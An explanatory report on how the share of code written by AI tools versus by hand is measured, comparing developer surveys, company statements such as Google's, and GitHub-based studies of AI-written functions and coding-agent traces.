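# How much production software is still written by hand? The evidence on AI coding tools across firms and sectors

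## What counts as production software, and as code written by hand

Software begins as source code, text in a programming language that a computer can run or translate into instructions. Until 2022, people wrote nearly all of it, with help from editors that completed single words and programs that generated routine files. Since then, tools built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have written a growing share. Published estimates of that share vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in counting methods.

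Production software is software in live use by customers or staff, such as a bank's payment system, a phone app or a hospital's nurse-scheduling program. Experiments, coursework and prototypes are excluded, but the same person may write both kinds of code with the same tools, and most ways of counting code don't separate the two. In *Percentage of Code Written*, an account of how its Windsurf coding tool computes AI figures, Cognition warns that a few people building toy projects can noticeably skew the number for a whole organisation.

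### From a request to a release

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the site rejects postcodes in lower case. Someone records the complaint as an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and a developer picks it up. The shop's code is kept in a repository, which also stores the history of its changes. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where edits don't affect anyone else's work, then changes two files, runs the tests and saves the result as a commit. Each commit has a short description, and anyone on the team can reverse it later.

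When the fix is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main code. It gathers the description, the commits, the results of automated checks and a view of every changed line in one place, according to GitHub's user guide *About pull requests*. Colleagues comment, the developer revises, and once the required reviews and checks have passed, someone merges the pull request and the fix becomes merged code. Some teams skip the review. Amplifying, which tracks the public activity of AI coding tools on GitHub, publishes a weekly count of merged pull requests that have no review record.

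The customers still have the old site until the shop puts the new version live. For many kinds of software, that means a release, a packaged version with a number and a list of changes. For a phone app, the release is the update in the app store. A SaaS product (software as a service, an application customers subscribe to and use over the internet) may have no packaged versions, because its makers can copy merged code onto their own servers several times a day. Merged code therefore reaches users much sooner for some products than for others, and a count of releases is of little use for studying a web service that never issues any.

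*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, treats the chain as a hierarchy in which lines make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. It finds that the gains from AI shrink from one end of this hierarchy to the other, from lines to releases. Some work also drops out between stages. Cursor (2026), which makes an AI code editor, reports that between 59% and 67% of the pull requests its cloud agents opened for users in June 2026 were merged, depending on how long the user's conversation with the agent had run.

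### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete came first. GitHub's Copilot, launched in June 2022, proposed the next lines as a person typed, and the person accepted them with a keystroke or kept typing. The developer still chose what to build, found the right place in the code, tested the result, committed it and answered the reviewers. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete enters the chain only at the writing of lines. It still changed the work a little. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw, and that the author of code was increasingly becoming its reviewer.

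Agents followed in early 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, until it completes a goal. A program sends the model the task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model replies that the task is done. Because error messages and failed tests go back into the conversation, the agent can correct its first attempts.

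With an interactive agent, a developer supervises this loop but does little of the typing. For the postcode fix, the developer would describe the fault, watch the agent find and edit the two files, stop it if it strayed from the task, approve the edits and make the commit.

An autonomous agent takes a task and returns a pull request. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. The developer's remaining work is to write an issue clear enough to act on, then review the result and merge it, send it back or close it. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, even these agents have no role in the last two stages, where pull requests add up to projects and projects to releases.

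The two kinds of agent overlap, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work as either. Demirer and colleagues find that the practical difference lies in the size of the task and how closely the agent is supervised. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from manual approval of every action to settings that let the agent do whatever it proposes. Many developers use all three generations of tool in a day, but use has shifted toward agents. By early 2026, more of Cursor's users worked with agents than with its autocomplete, according to *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

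### Whose code is it?

Hand-written code is code a person wrote without AI. AI-assisted code is code a person wrote with suggestions or partial drafts from AI. Agent-written code is code an agent wrote entirely, even if a person asked for it and reviewed it.

Real pull requests mix all three. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of how reviewers judge AI-authored changes, separates AI assistance from AI authorship in a similar way, but notes that reviewers rarely know where each line came from. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) inspected the history of 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made every substantive change in 67% of the pull requests, a person had made some of these changes in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. The study could not settle the remaining 5%. The label on a pull request is therefore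 a fair guide to whether an agent took part, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote a given line.

Code can also look hand-written when it is not. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI from well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer changes to. Of these policies, 49% require contributors to disclose AI use. Only 13% of the specific items that the policies ask contributors to disclose concern how much of the work AI did. The policy of Requests, a popular Python library, instead requires contributors to remove the tags that name an AI tool as co-author and to take ownership of every line.

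That last demand reflects a common view of responsibility. Of the policies, 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and explaining the change, and 43% state that the human contributor is responsible for it. A developer can therefore spend hours on a change without writing any of it by hand.

### The choices behind an AI share

An AI share is the part of a stated body of code that someone attributes to AI. Almost every published version has the same form:

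AI share = AI's code ÷ (AI's code + people's code)

The terms are hard to define, starting with the unit. Chandra and Tabachnyk divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text. By that measure, AI completed 50% of code characters at Google in mid-2024. *AI activity and impact*, a manual from the programming-software maker JetBrains, calculates the same kind of fraction from committed lines. One could also count functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), but then someone has to decide who wrote a function that an agent drafted and a person half rewrote.

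Counts in units larger than a line, such as commits, depend partly on how each tool divides its work. Amplifying reports that Google's agent Jules averages about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub's Copilot agent about 2, so Jules would have a larger share of commits even if both finished the same number of tasks. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger than those made by people alone, so agents' share of commits will understate their share of lines.

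Very large changes distort a count of lines. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with an invented repository of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches again. As a result, 91% of the added lines change soon after they go in, but only 1% of the pull requests do.

When code is counted matters as much as the unit. An AI tool may suggest code that nobody accepts, and a developer may accept code that never leaves their machine. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a firm that sells engineering statistics, gives the example of an engineer who accepts 200 AI lines while making a 10-line pull request. Anthropic offers Claude Code customers a count of accepted lines, which includes lines later deleted, and a count of merged lines, which leaves out lines deleted before the merge. Cognition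 counts code at the commit, so it excludes AI code that a developer deletes before committing.

Counting only the code that remains months after merging seems to change the AI share very little. Rahman and colleagues followed the lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months and found that later commits had altered or removed 23% of the agents' lines and 30% of the human ones. At those rates, if agents wrote half of a project's merged lines, they would account for about 52% of the lines still untouched at the end. It is unclear whether agent code really lasts longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed the same data with different methods in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed code from the autonomous agent Devin changing sooner than human code, but only 3 did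 once they allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together. Differences of this size barely move an AI share in either direction, whereas the gap between accepted and merged code can be twentyfold.

The share of code attributed to AI also depends on whether autocomplete counts. The sample data in Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, a manual for extracting such figures from its editor, include a commit of 120 added lines: 50 from autocomplete, 40 from an agent and 30 from neither. The AI share of that commit is 75% if autocomplete counts and 33% if only the agent does. Cognition's tool at first counted only autocomplete suggestions as AI code, and most customers saw shares of 30% to 50%. When it began to include the agent's edits on June 12, 2025, the shares rose dramatically overnight, although the customers' code had not changed.

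Code that an AI drafts and a developer edits is harder to classify. Suppose an agent drafts a passage and a developer rewrites 30% of it. Cognition credits the developer with the rewritten part and the AI with the rest. Anthropic credits Claude Code with none of the passage, because its count of merged lines excludes code that differs from the agent's version by more than 20%. *AI-assisted engineering* (Reock, 2026), a survey-based report from the software-measurement company DX, counts code that reached the main version without "major human rewrites", and each developer judges what is major. By that definition, developers estimated that AI wrote 27.4% of their merged code in the months around the start of 2026.

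DX had to ask developers because telemetry, the usage records that a tool collects automatically, covers only the tools that send it. Cursor calculates "non-AI" lines by subtracting the lines it can identify as AI-generated from the total. A function that a developer copies from a chatbot in another window would therefore be counted as non-AI. This tends to make a vendor's figure understate the share of code written by AI, though other factors may inflate it.

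An invented month shows how far such rules can pull apart. A team merges 40 pull requests, which add 10,000 lines between them.

| Pull requests | Number | Lines from AI | Lines typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an autonomous agent alone | 6 | 1,200 | 0 |
| From a developer using AI | 26 | 3,300 | 4,700 |
| From a developer without AI | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 40 | 4,500 | 5,500 |

One manager counts merged pull requests with at least one AI-written line, a figure Anthropic's dashboard also shows, and gets 32 out of 40, or 80%. Another measures the share of merged lines written by AI and gets 45%. A third counts only the lines in the agent's own pull requests, to see how much work the team hands over completely, and gets 12%. All three figures are correct. If a developer then has an agent generate a 10,000-line file of test data, the second manager's figure rises to 73%, while the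 first manager's barely changes. Anthropic's dashboard excludes such files for this reason, but Cognition's measure doesn't even separate code from documentation.

### Share and amount

A falling share of hand-written code suggests that people are writing less code. They may be, but the share alone cannot establish it.

Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a month, all by hand. With AI tools it now produces 3,000 lines a month, of which 900 are written by hand. The hand-written share has fallen from 100% to 30%, but the amount of hand-written code has fallen by 10%. If the team's total had stayed at 1,000 lines, the same 30% share would have meant 300 lines written by hand, a drop of 70%.

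The amount of code written by hand is the hand-written share multiplied by total output, so the share alone is not enough to work it out. If a team that used to write all its code by hand now produces four times as much, and AI writes 75% of it, people still write as much code as before. Companies that publish an AI share seldom publish total output.

Lines of code are also a crude measure of work. Cognition cautions that AI tends to produce boilerplate, the repetitive code that every program needs, while people write the core logic, which can be ten or a hundred times shorter but takes disproportionately long. If so, the team's 900 lines may well take longer to write than the old 1,000 did, because AI now writes the easy ones.

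### New code and the existing codebase

Most production software is older than AI coding tools. The AI share of a codebase covers all the code accumulated since the project began, so it changes far more slowly than the AI share of the new code a team adds in a given period.

AI's share of a codebase can be much lower than its share of new code. Suppose a codebase of 10 million lines gains 1 million a year, AI writes half of the new lines, and nobody deletes anything. AI will have written 4.5% of the codebase after one year (500,000 of 11 million lines), 17% after five and 25% after ten. If the team also removes 1 million of the original lines each year, AI's share reaches 25% in five years. In a product that a start-up began last month, the two shares are the same because there is no older code.

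News reports often compare AI's share of new code with its share of all the code in a project. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* compares that figure with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Read literally, Nadella's figure covers all the code in those projects, old and new. In a large old project, a share that high would imply that AI had written most of the recent code or that much of the older code had been rewritten.

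## What developers and companies report about AI-written code

Most published figures for the share of new code written by AI come from surveys that ask developers or their managers for an estimate, or from companies' statements about their own code. Both kinds of figure rose steeply between 2024 and 2026, but figures for the same few months can differ by tens of percentage points.

### How much developers say they still write by hand

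Most surveys measure only how much code AI writes, but JetBrains also asked developers how much they write without it. Between May and July 2026, it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports average estimates of about 47% for code fully generated by AI agents, 38% for code written with some AI assistance, and 27% for code written with none.

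Individual developers were often far from these averages. More than half wrote less than 20% of their code by hand, and one in five wrote no code by hand. But only about 22% had agents write more than 80% of their code. Even among developers who mainly used Claude Code, the share was only 32%, and it was 42% among those who mainly used OpenAI's Codex.

JetBrains also ran a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers resemble each other. It produced three groups:

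| Group | Share of developers | Agent-written | AI-assisted | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Manual coders make up less than a quarter of developers, but if every developer produced the same amount of code, they would write about 60% of all hand-written code. The amount of code still written by hand therefore depends heavily on the developers who have changed their habits least.

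The three overall averages add up to 112% because developers didn't give exact percentages. For each category, they chose 0%, 100% or one of five ranges in between, such as 1–20%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of the range. If a developer's code was 98% agent-written, 1% AI-assisted and 1% hand-written, JetBrains would have recorded 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%. The total can also fall below 100%, as with a split of 40%, 40% and 20%, which would add up to 71.5%.

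JetBrains attributes the excess to these ranges and adds that people's own reports may not always be accurate. The ranges can't explain all of the excess. If a developer's true percentages add up to 100%, the recorded ones can add up to at most 111.5%, but the averages for the AI-assisted coders add up to about 120%. Some of these developers must have overstated a category or counted the same code twice, perhaps as agent-written because an agent drafted it and as AI-assisted because they then edited it. JetBrains set loose limits for filtering out inconsistent answers, discarding a set only if the bottoms of its three ranges added up to more than 150% or the tops to less than 80%.

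Dividing each average by 1.12 makes the total 100%, with about 42% of code agent-written, 34% AI-assisted and 24% hand-written. This assumes that developers overstated all three categories by the same proportion. The hand-written share would be 15% if the whole 12-point excess came from that category, and 27% if none of it did. "About a quarter" is a reasonable estimate, though the true share could be further below it than above it.

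JetBrains's figure of a quarter is an average across developers, not a share of all lines of code. Suppose one developer produces 9,000 lines a month, 90% of them agent-written, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10% of them agent-written. The average of their answers is 50%, but agents wrote 82% of the code. If developers who rely on agents produce more code than those who don't, the hand-written share of all new code is lower than the average share developers report. Nearly every survey of this kind has the same limitation.

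JetBrains selected its survey sample more carefully than most. It ran the survey in eight languages, set quotas for each region, and weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. The weighting matters because AI use varies by language and region. C and C++ developers still write 38% of their code by hand, and developers in East Asia are about twice as likely as those in Europe to leave nearly everything to agents. Weighting can't remove every bias, however, and JetBrains acknowledged in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covers the previous year's survey, that users of its products may have been more likely to respond.

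### DX's quarterly figures

JetBrains has published only one round of answers to its question about agents. DX, a software-measurement company, has published an estimate of the share of code written by AI for every quarter since late 2025. It counts only AI-written code that was merged without major human rewrites, which is a narrower definition than most.

Reock's first figure for the AI share of code was 22%, for the last quarter of 2025, based on developers' estimates at 266 companies. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reported 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, from more than 500 organisations, a smaller rise than DX had expected. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) put the share at 52.7% for April to June, nearly double the previous quarter's figure.

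DX also revised the figures for the earlier quarters, to 24% and 34%. The 6.6-point revision to the early 2026 figure was larger than the 5.4-point rise it had originally announced for that quarter.

DX may have changed how it measures the AI share of code. In April, Reock wrote that future reports would compare developers' estimates with an automatic count taken from version control, the system that records changes to code. The July report lists which of its measures come from automatic records and which from surveys, but the AI share is on neither list. Elsewhere DX files the share under "AI-specific telemetry", but that category also includes developers' own estimates of time saved. The reported AI share rose by almost 19 points in a single quarter, and if the series mixes estimates with automatic counts, some of that rise comes from the change of method.

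A real jump is plausible. Reock suggested in April that coding models had improved sharply in late 2025 but that most teams had not yet adapted how they work. That would explain a delayed rise. DX argued in July that AI code spreads through a codebase via reviews and shared libraries. This explanation is weaker because it concerns the code a company has accumulated, while DX's definition covers code as it is merged.

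The early estimates also seem unreliable. In late 2025, developers who used AI daily attributed 24% of their merged code to it, while those who used it only monthly attributed just over 20%. A tool used once a month is unlikely to write a fifth of someone's code, so many of these answers were probably rough guesses. The next quarter's figures were more plausible, with the share rising to 30.8% among daily users and increasing by less among less frequent users.

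### Other surveys, other definitions

Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, asked about a much broader category. Its respondents estimated that 42% of the code they committed was AI-generated or AI-assisted. In its own summary, Sonar shortens this to say that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code", which makes it sound like DX's measure. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), the question covered code from 2025 that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and all 979 respondents had used AI at work in the preceding year. If one developer in ten used no AI and was counted as zero, the average for all developers would have been about 38%.

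Respondents to Sonar's survey expected the share to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Those forecasts may already be too low. The closest equivalent in the JetBrains survey is the combined share of agent-written and AI-assisted code, which is 76% after rescaling. The measures differ slightly because JetBrains asked about any AI assistance, while Sonar asked about significant assistance.

Web developers reported higher figures than the developers in DX's early samples. In State of Web Dev AI, an open survey that 7,258 people completed, the average share of code generated by AI rose from about 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026 (Askayo, 2026, *The Hype Meets the Data*). The survey's organisers warned that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it (reproduced in beSpacific, *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

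Managers may see things differently from developers. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 technology leaders in the United States, all managers or above at organisations that already use AI to develop software. Of these, 67% said that AI generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code output. (Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does.) Another 15% put the share higher, and 18% put it lower. Using the middle of each range, as JetBrains did, gives an average of about 61%.

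New Relic concludes that the typical organisation now works in a codebase "mostly written by something other than a person". Its survey question covered a week's output, not the whole codebase, so the answers don't support this conclusion. The AI share also depends a lot on whether heavily rewritten code counts as AI-generated. Of the leaders, 41% said that at least half of their AI-generated code needs significant rework. If AI generates 60% of an organisation's code and people heavily rewrite half of that before merging it, the AI share is 60% by New Relic's definition and 30% by DX's.

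| Survey | Who estimated | Code covered | What counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reock (DX) | Developers at 266 companies | Merged, late 2025 | AI code without major human rewrites | 22% |
| Reock (DX) | Developers at 500+ organisations | Merged, early 2026 | The same | 27.4% |
| DX | 500+ organisations; method unclear | April–June 2026 | "AI-authored" code | 52.7% |
| Sonar | 979 users of AI | Committed or contributed in 2025 | Generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
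| Askayo (State of Web Dev AI) | 7,258 web developers | Their own code, 2026 | Generated by AI | 56% |
| New Relic | 200 managers and executives | Organisation's weekly output, 2026 | Generated or significantly refactored | About 61% |
| JetBrains | 15,000+ developers | Produced for work in one month, mid-2026 | Fully generated by agents | 42% (rescaled) |
| JetBrains | The same | The same | Agent-written or AI-assisted | 76% (rescaled) |

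The two JetBrains rows show the effect of wording most clearly because they cover the same people in the same month. Counting AI-assisted code raises the share by 34 points. The gap between DX's figure for early 2026 and the New Relic average is just as large, and a reader could easily take it for a disagreement about the facts.

The date can matter almost as much. The web developers' figure doubled in a year, so Sonar's 42% for 2025 and DX's 52.7% for mid-2026 could both be right even if their definitions were identical. The effect of the sample is harder to isolate. Sonar left out people who don't use AI, and New Relic surveyed mostly large companies that had already adopted it. DX acknowledges that its customers have invested in measuring developers' productivity, and they may not be typical. EconoTimes, which compares Sonar's and New Relic's figures with Google's, points out that averaging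 such numbers would not produce a share for the whole industry.

### How many developers use AI, and how often

Surveys of AI use have larger samples and simpler questions, and news reports often quote them alongside figures for the share of code written by AI. These surveys measure whether people use AI, not how much of their code it writes. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, includes a yes-or-no question in its *Survey Questions*, "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?" Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an error message once a week would answer yes, and so would someone who hasn't typed a line of code in months.

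In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents said they used AI (Google Cloud, 2025), up from 76% a year earlier (TechTarget, 2025). Nearly 5,000 technology professionals took part in June and July (DORA, 2025). There is little room left for this figure to rise, and it is a poor measure of how much code AI writes. At the end of 2025, Reock found that 91% of developers at DX's client companies used AI coding tools, but AI wrote 22% of their merged code.

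Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the respondents who used coding assistants or agents, 73% used them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About a third of the people who used any AI tool daily did so for four hours or more. Stack Overflow also states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but its published breakdown suggests that the figure is 80% of daily users.

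Even the hours developers spend using AI don't show what share of their code it wrote. The most common use of AI in development was generating code in areas the developer already knew (67%), but 61% used it for debugging, which can take an afternoon and change only one line. An agent can write hundreds of lines while its user does other work.

The share of all respondents to Stack Overflow's survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2026 survey isn't directly comparable because Stack Overflow replaced its general question about AI tools with a list of kinds of tool and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Respondents also choose to take part, and most find the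 survey through Stack Overflow's own site or mailing list.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used AI agents at work daily. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 37% did in a separate poll in April 2026. The poll may have reached a different mix of people, and its daily users included many senior executives, who probably wrote little production software. But 40% of developers in the poll used agents daily, so the executives don't account for the increase.

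### What Google counts

Google has published the best-known series of company figures. On an earnings call in October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse #113*). At the time, critics were accusing technology companies of overselling the returns on their AI spending (Fortune, 2024). Google's figure was 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

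None of these statements came with a formula for calculating AI's share of code. The closest is the character count that Chandra and Tabachnyk described in June 2024, which put the share at 50%. Four months later, Pichai said "more than a quarter". AI's share is unlikely to have halved in that time, so Pichai was almost certainly using a different measure.

The two figures may differ because the June formula excluded pasted text, but that alone would explain the gap between 50% and 25% only if pasted text made up half of all new code. For the October figure, Google may instead have counted code after review, when engineers had already deleted or rewritten some of what they accepted, or included code from older automatic tools that don't use language models. Google hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right, or whether the 2026 figure uses the same method as the 2024 one. The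 method matters because agents edit whole files, and the June formula covered only completions in an editor.

On February 4, 2026, Google's finance chief still put the AI-generated share of new code at about 50%, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New Code* (2026). Pichai announced 75% only eleven weeks later. The finance chief may have been repeating the autumn figure, or engineers may have switched to agents very quickly. Pichai described the new way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising groups of agents. A broader definition of AI-generated code may also have contributed. Some of Cognition's customers saw their AI share jump overnight when Cognition's tool began to count agents' edits.

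"New code" may also include a good deal of rewritten old code. TechSpot reported that Google's engineers use its Gemini models to write new features, but also to refactor code and migrate it, for instance to a newer version of a programming language. A migration can change thousands of files without adding anything a user would notice. If Google counts the changed lines as new, a few large migrations could raise the AI share without reducing the amount of code engineers write by hand for other work.

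Even if Google's figures are accurate, they don't show how much less code its engineers write. The share of new code not generated by AI fell from about 75% to 25% between October 2024 and April 2026, but if total output tripled in that time, the amount of such code stayed the same.

### Microsoft, Meta and figures at second hand

Microsoft's figure is older and vaguer. In April 2025, Nadella put it at 20% to 30% for only some of the company's projects, and he didn't say which ones or whether he counted autocomplete.

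Other people tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat the number. According to New Relic's report, which cites press coverage, Microsoft says that AI "now authors 30% of its codebase". This uses only the upper end of Nadella's range and applies it to the whole company instead of some projects. The same page gives Google's figure as 75% of its code, omitting that the figure is for new code. It also lists an estimate by the chief executive of Salesforce, a maker of business software, that AI handles 30% to 50% of the company's workload, which isn't a measure of code.

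Meta has published targets for AI-written code. New Relic cites a target of 50% for 2026, while Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year. A more detailed version of the target is for 65% of engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers committed the same amount, meeting that goal would put AI's share of Meta's code at 49% or more, even if the other 35% used no AI. The same target could therefore be reported as either "50%" or "75%". "Use AI for" is also a looser phrase than "generated by AI", and the targets don't show how much AI-written code Meta has achieved.

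Snap, the maker of Snapchat, reported in 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. That is close to Google's figure, but neither company has shown how it counts AI-generated code, so the two figures can't be reliably compared.

Targets for AI use can also raise the reported share of AI-written code. Google ties the use of AI tools to some employees' performance reviews, according to TechSpot. An engineer whose review depends on using AI has a reason to ask an agent for a change that would be quicker to type by hand, and to describe borderline code as AI-generated when asked.

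### How far to trust the figures

Survey respondents estimate from memory. Few developers track which lines they wrote and which AI wrote, and an agent can produce more code in a morning than its user would remember typing in a week. JetBrains asked about the previous month, which is easier to recall than the full year Sonar asked about. Developers can also misjudge their own work with AI. In one experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

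Nearly all of these publishers have a commercial interest in AI coding. Google sells AI models and coding tools, and JetBrains sells programming software with AI features. Sonar found in its survey that AI code needs more checking, and it sells tools that check code. New Relic concludes in its report that AI code makes it essential to monitor programs while they run, and it sells software for doing so. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of answers to companies that build AI.

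For most of these companies, a high AI share is better advertising than a low one, and they can choose not to publish a disappointing number. DX is an exception because it earns its money from measurement whatever the result. Reock presented the 22% figure as a check on vendors' marketing, and the following quarter DX published a rise that it said was smaller than expected.

The direction of change is more reliable than any single level. If a survey's respondents always overstate AI's share by the same amount, subtracting one year's answer from the next removes the overstatement. The web developers' average doubled in a year, DX's revised series more than doubled in two quarters, and Google's figure tripled in eighteen months. Daily use of agents in Stack Overflow's polls rose from 14% to 37%. These increases could all be illusory only if the errors in all four sources had grown quickly at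 the same time.

Some reporting errors probably grew, because employers now press people to use AI and agents have made it more natural to call code AI-generated. These changes could exaggerate the rise, but their effect would have to be very large to produce all of it. In the JetBrains results, more than half of developers put their hand-written code below 20%. Even if many of them reported only half the true share, most developers in the results would still have been writing less than 40% of their code by hand.

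The share of new code that professional developers write by hand has fallen substantially, and by mid-2026 it was less than half for most of those surveyed. It is unclear from these surveys how far the amount of handwritten code has fallen, because none of them combines the share with a count of each developer's total output.

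## What public code and platform records show

Researchers can also estimate how much code AI writes without using surveys. They can train a program, called a classifier, to recognise AI-written code from the code alone, or they can count the marks that coding agents leave in a project's records. Most of this work uses GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, because anyone can read its public projects.

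### Recognising AI-written code

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used a classifier to identify AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and a smaller share in the other countries studied.

According to a 2025 draft of the study, the researchers trained the classifier on functions whose authorship they knew. The human examples were about 4,000 functions, taken from code that developers had put on GitHub in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and from solutions to programming exercises. For the AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Each AI function therefore did the same job as a human one, so the classifier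 had to learn to distinguish them by how they were written rather than by what they did.

The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Given one AI function and one human function at random, it would rate the AI function as the likelier AI product about 96% of the time. That still leaves many errors across millions of functions, so they corrected the totals:

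AI share = (share flagged as AI − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose, using invented rates, that the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it flags 33% of the functions in a sample, the estimated AI share is (33 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or about 29%. If it wrongly flagged 15% of human functions in real projects, the same result would mean an AI share of only 24%. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the classifier's error rates on GitHub match those in the test.

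The trend over time suggests that this assumption was reasonable. In the draft, the estimated share was close to zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. False alarms alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The same classifier may not work as well today, because its AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may write differently.

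The 29% also covers a narrow range of code. The draft included only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, which leaves out most small repairs to existing code. More importantly, the data end around the end of 2024, before agents spread. Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, announced in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* that the US share rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. That is close to the "more than a quarter" that Google reported in October 2024, but both figures describe a period when most developers used autocomplete and chatbots.

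### What happened to output

Daniotti and colleagues also measured how much code each developer contributed, which none of the surveys did. They compared each developer's commits in quarters with more and less AI use, adjusting for changes that affected all developers in a given quarter. They estimate that AI use at the US level raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The gains went almost entirely to experienced developers.

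AI may not have caused all of this increase. A developer with a deadline might both commit more and use AI more often. The researchers repeated the analysis on data from before 2022, when nearly anything the classifier flagged had to be a false alarm, and found no significant link with output. This test makes it less likely that the classifier mistakes the style of busy programmers for AI, but it can't rule out that busy programmers use more AI. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the estimate too low. Daniotti and colleagues had put the increase at 2.4% in the draft, so the result also depends on the choice of data and method.

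Together, the two estimates give a rough figure for how much code people still write by hand. If the number of functions rose in line with the number of commits, developers who would have written 100 functions without AI produced 103.6 with it. AI wrote about 30 of these and people wrote about 74, a fall of about 26% in hand-written code. The fall was smaller if AI also led developers to put more functions in each commit. Even so, in late 2024 AI seems to have mostly written code that people would otherwise have typed.

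### The traces agents leave

Agents are easier to track than autocomplete because many leave traces in code repositories. Some have their own GitHub accounts, and others add a line to the commit message naming the agent as co-author. Developers also keep configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, that contain instructions for agents working on the project.

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 active public projects for such marks in February 2026. About 12% had an agent's configuration file or a setting that kept such a file out of the public repository. Another 10% had neither but had commits or pull requests marked as an agent's work, bringing the total to 22%. Only 61% of the projects with files had any marked commits. If the same share holds for agent-using projects without files, the true total is closer to 29%.

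*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share of projects with traces of coding agents at 15–19% in October 2025. By the end of May 2026, the range had risen to 32–38%, roughly doubling in under eight months. When Robbes and colleagues manually checked about 400 commits marked with such traces, they judged only 2% to be clear errors.

These percentages are shares of projects, and a project counts if it has even one marked commit. Among projects with agent files, 35% had no marked commits, and agents took part in more than a fifth of commits in only 19%. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, cautions that a file's presence doesn't show whether anyone uses an agent.

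Commit counts come closer to measuring the code itself. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In projects with at least one AI-marked commit between December 2025 and April 2026, AI-marked commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December to 6.7% in March, excluding routine bots. DX's revised figure for merged code in the same quarter was 34%. Some of the gap comes from comparing open-source projects with companies, and some from counting commits rather than the amount of code, since agents' commits tend to be larger. Many agents also leave no mark that this kind of search can find.

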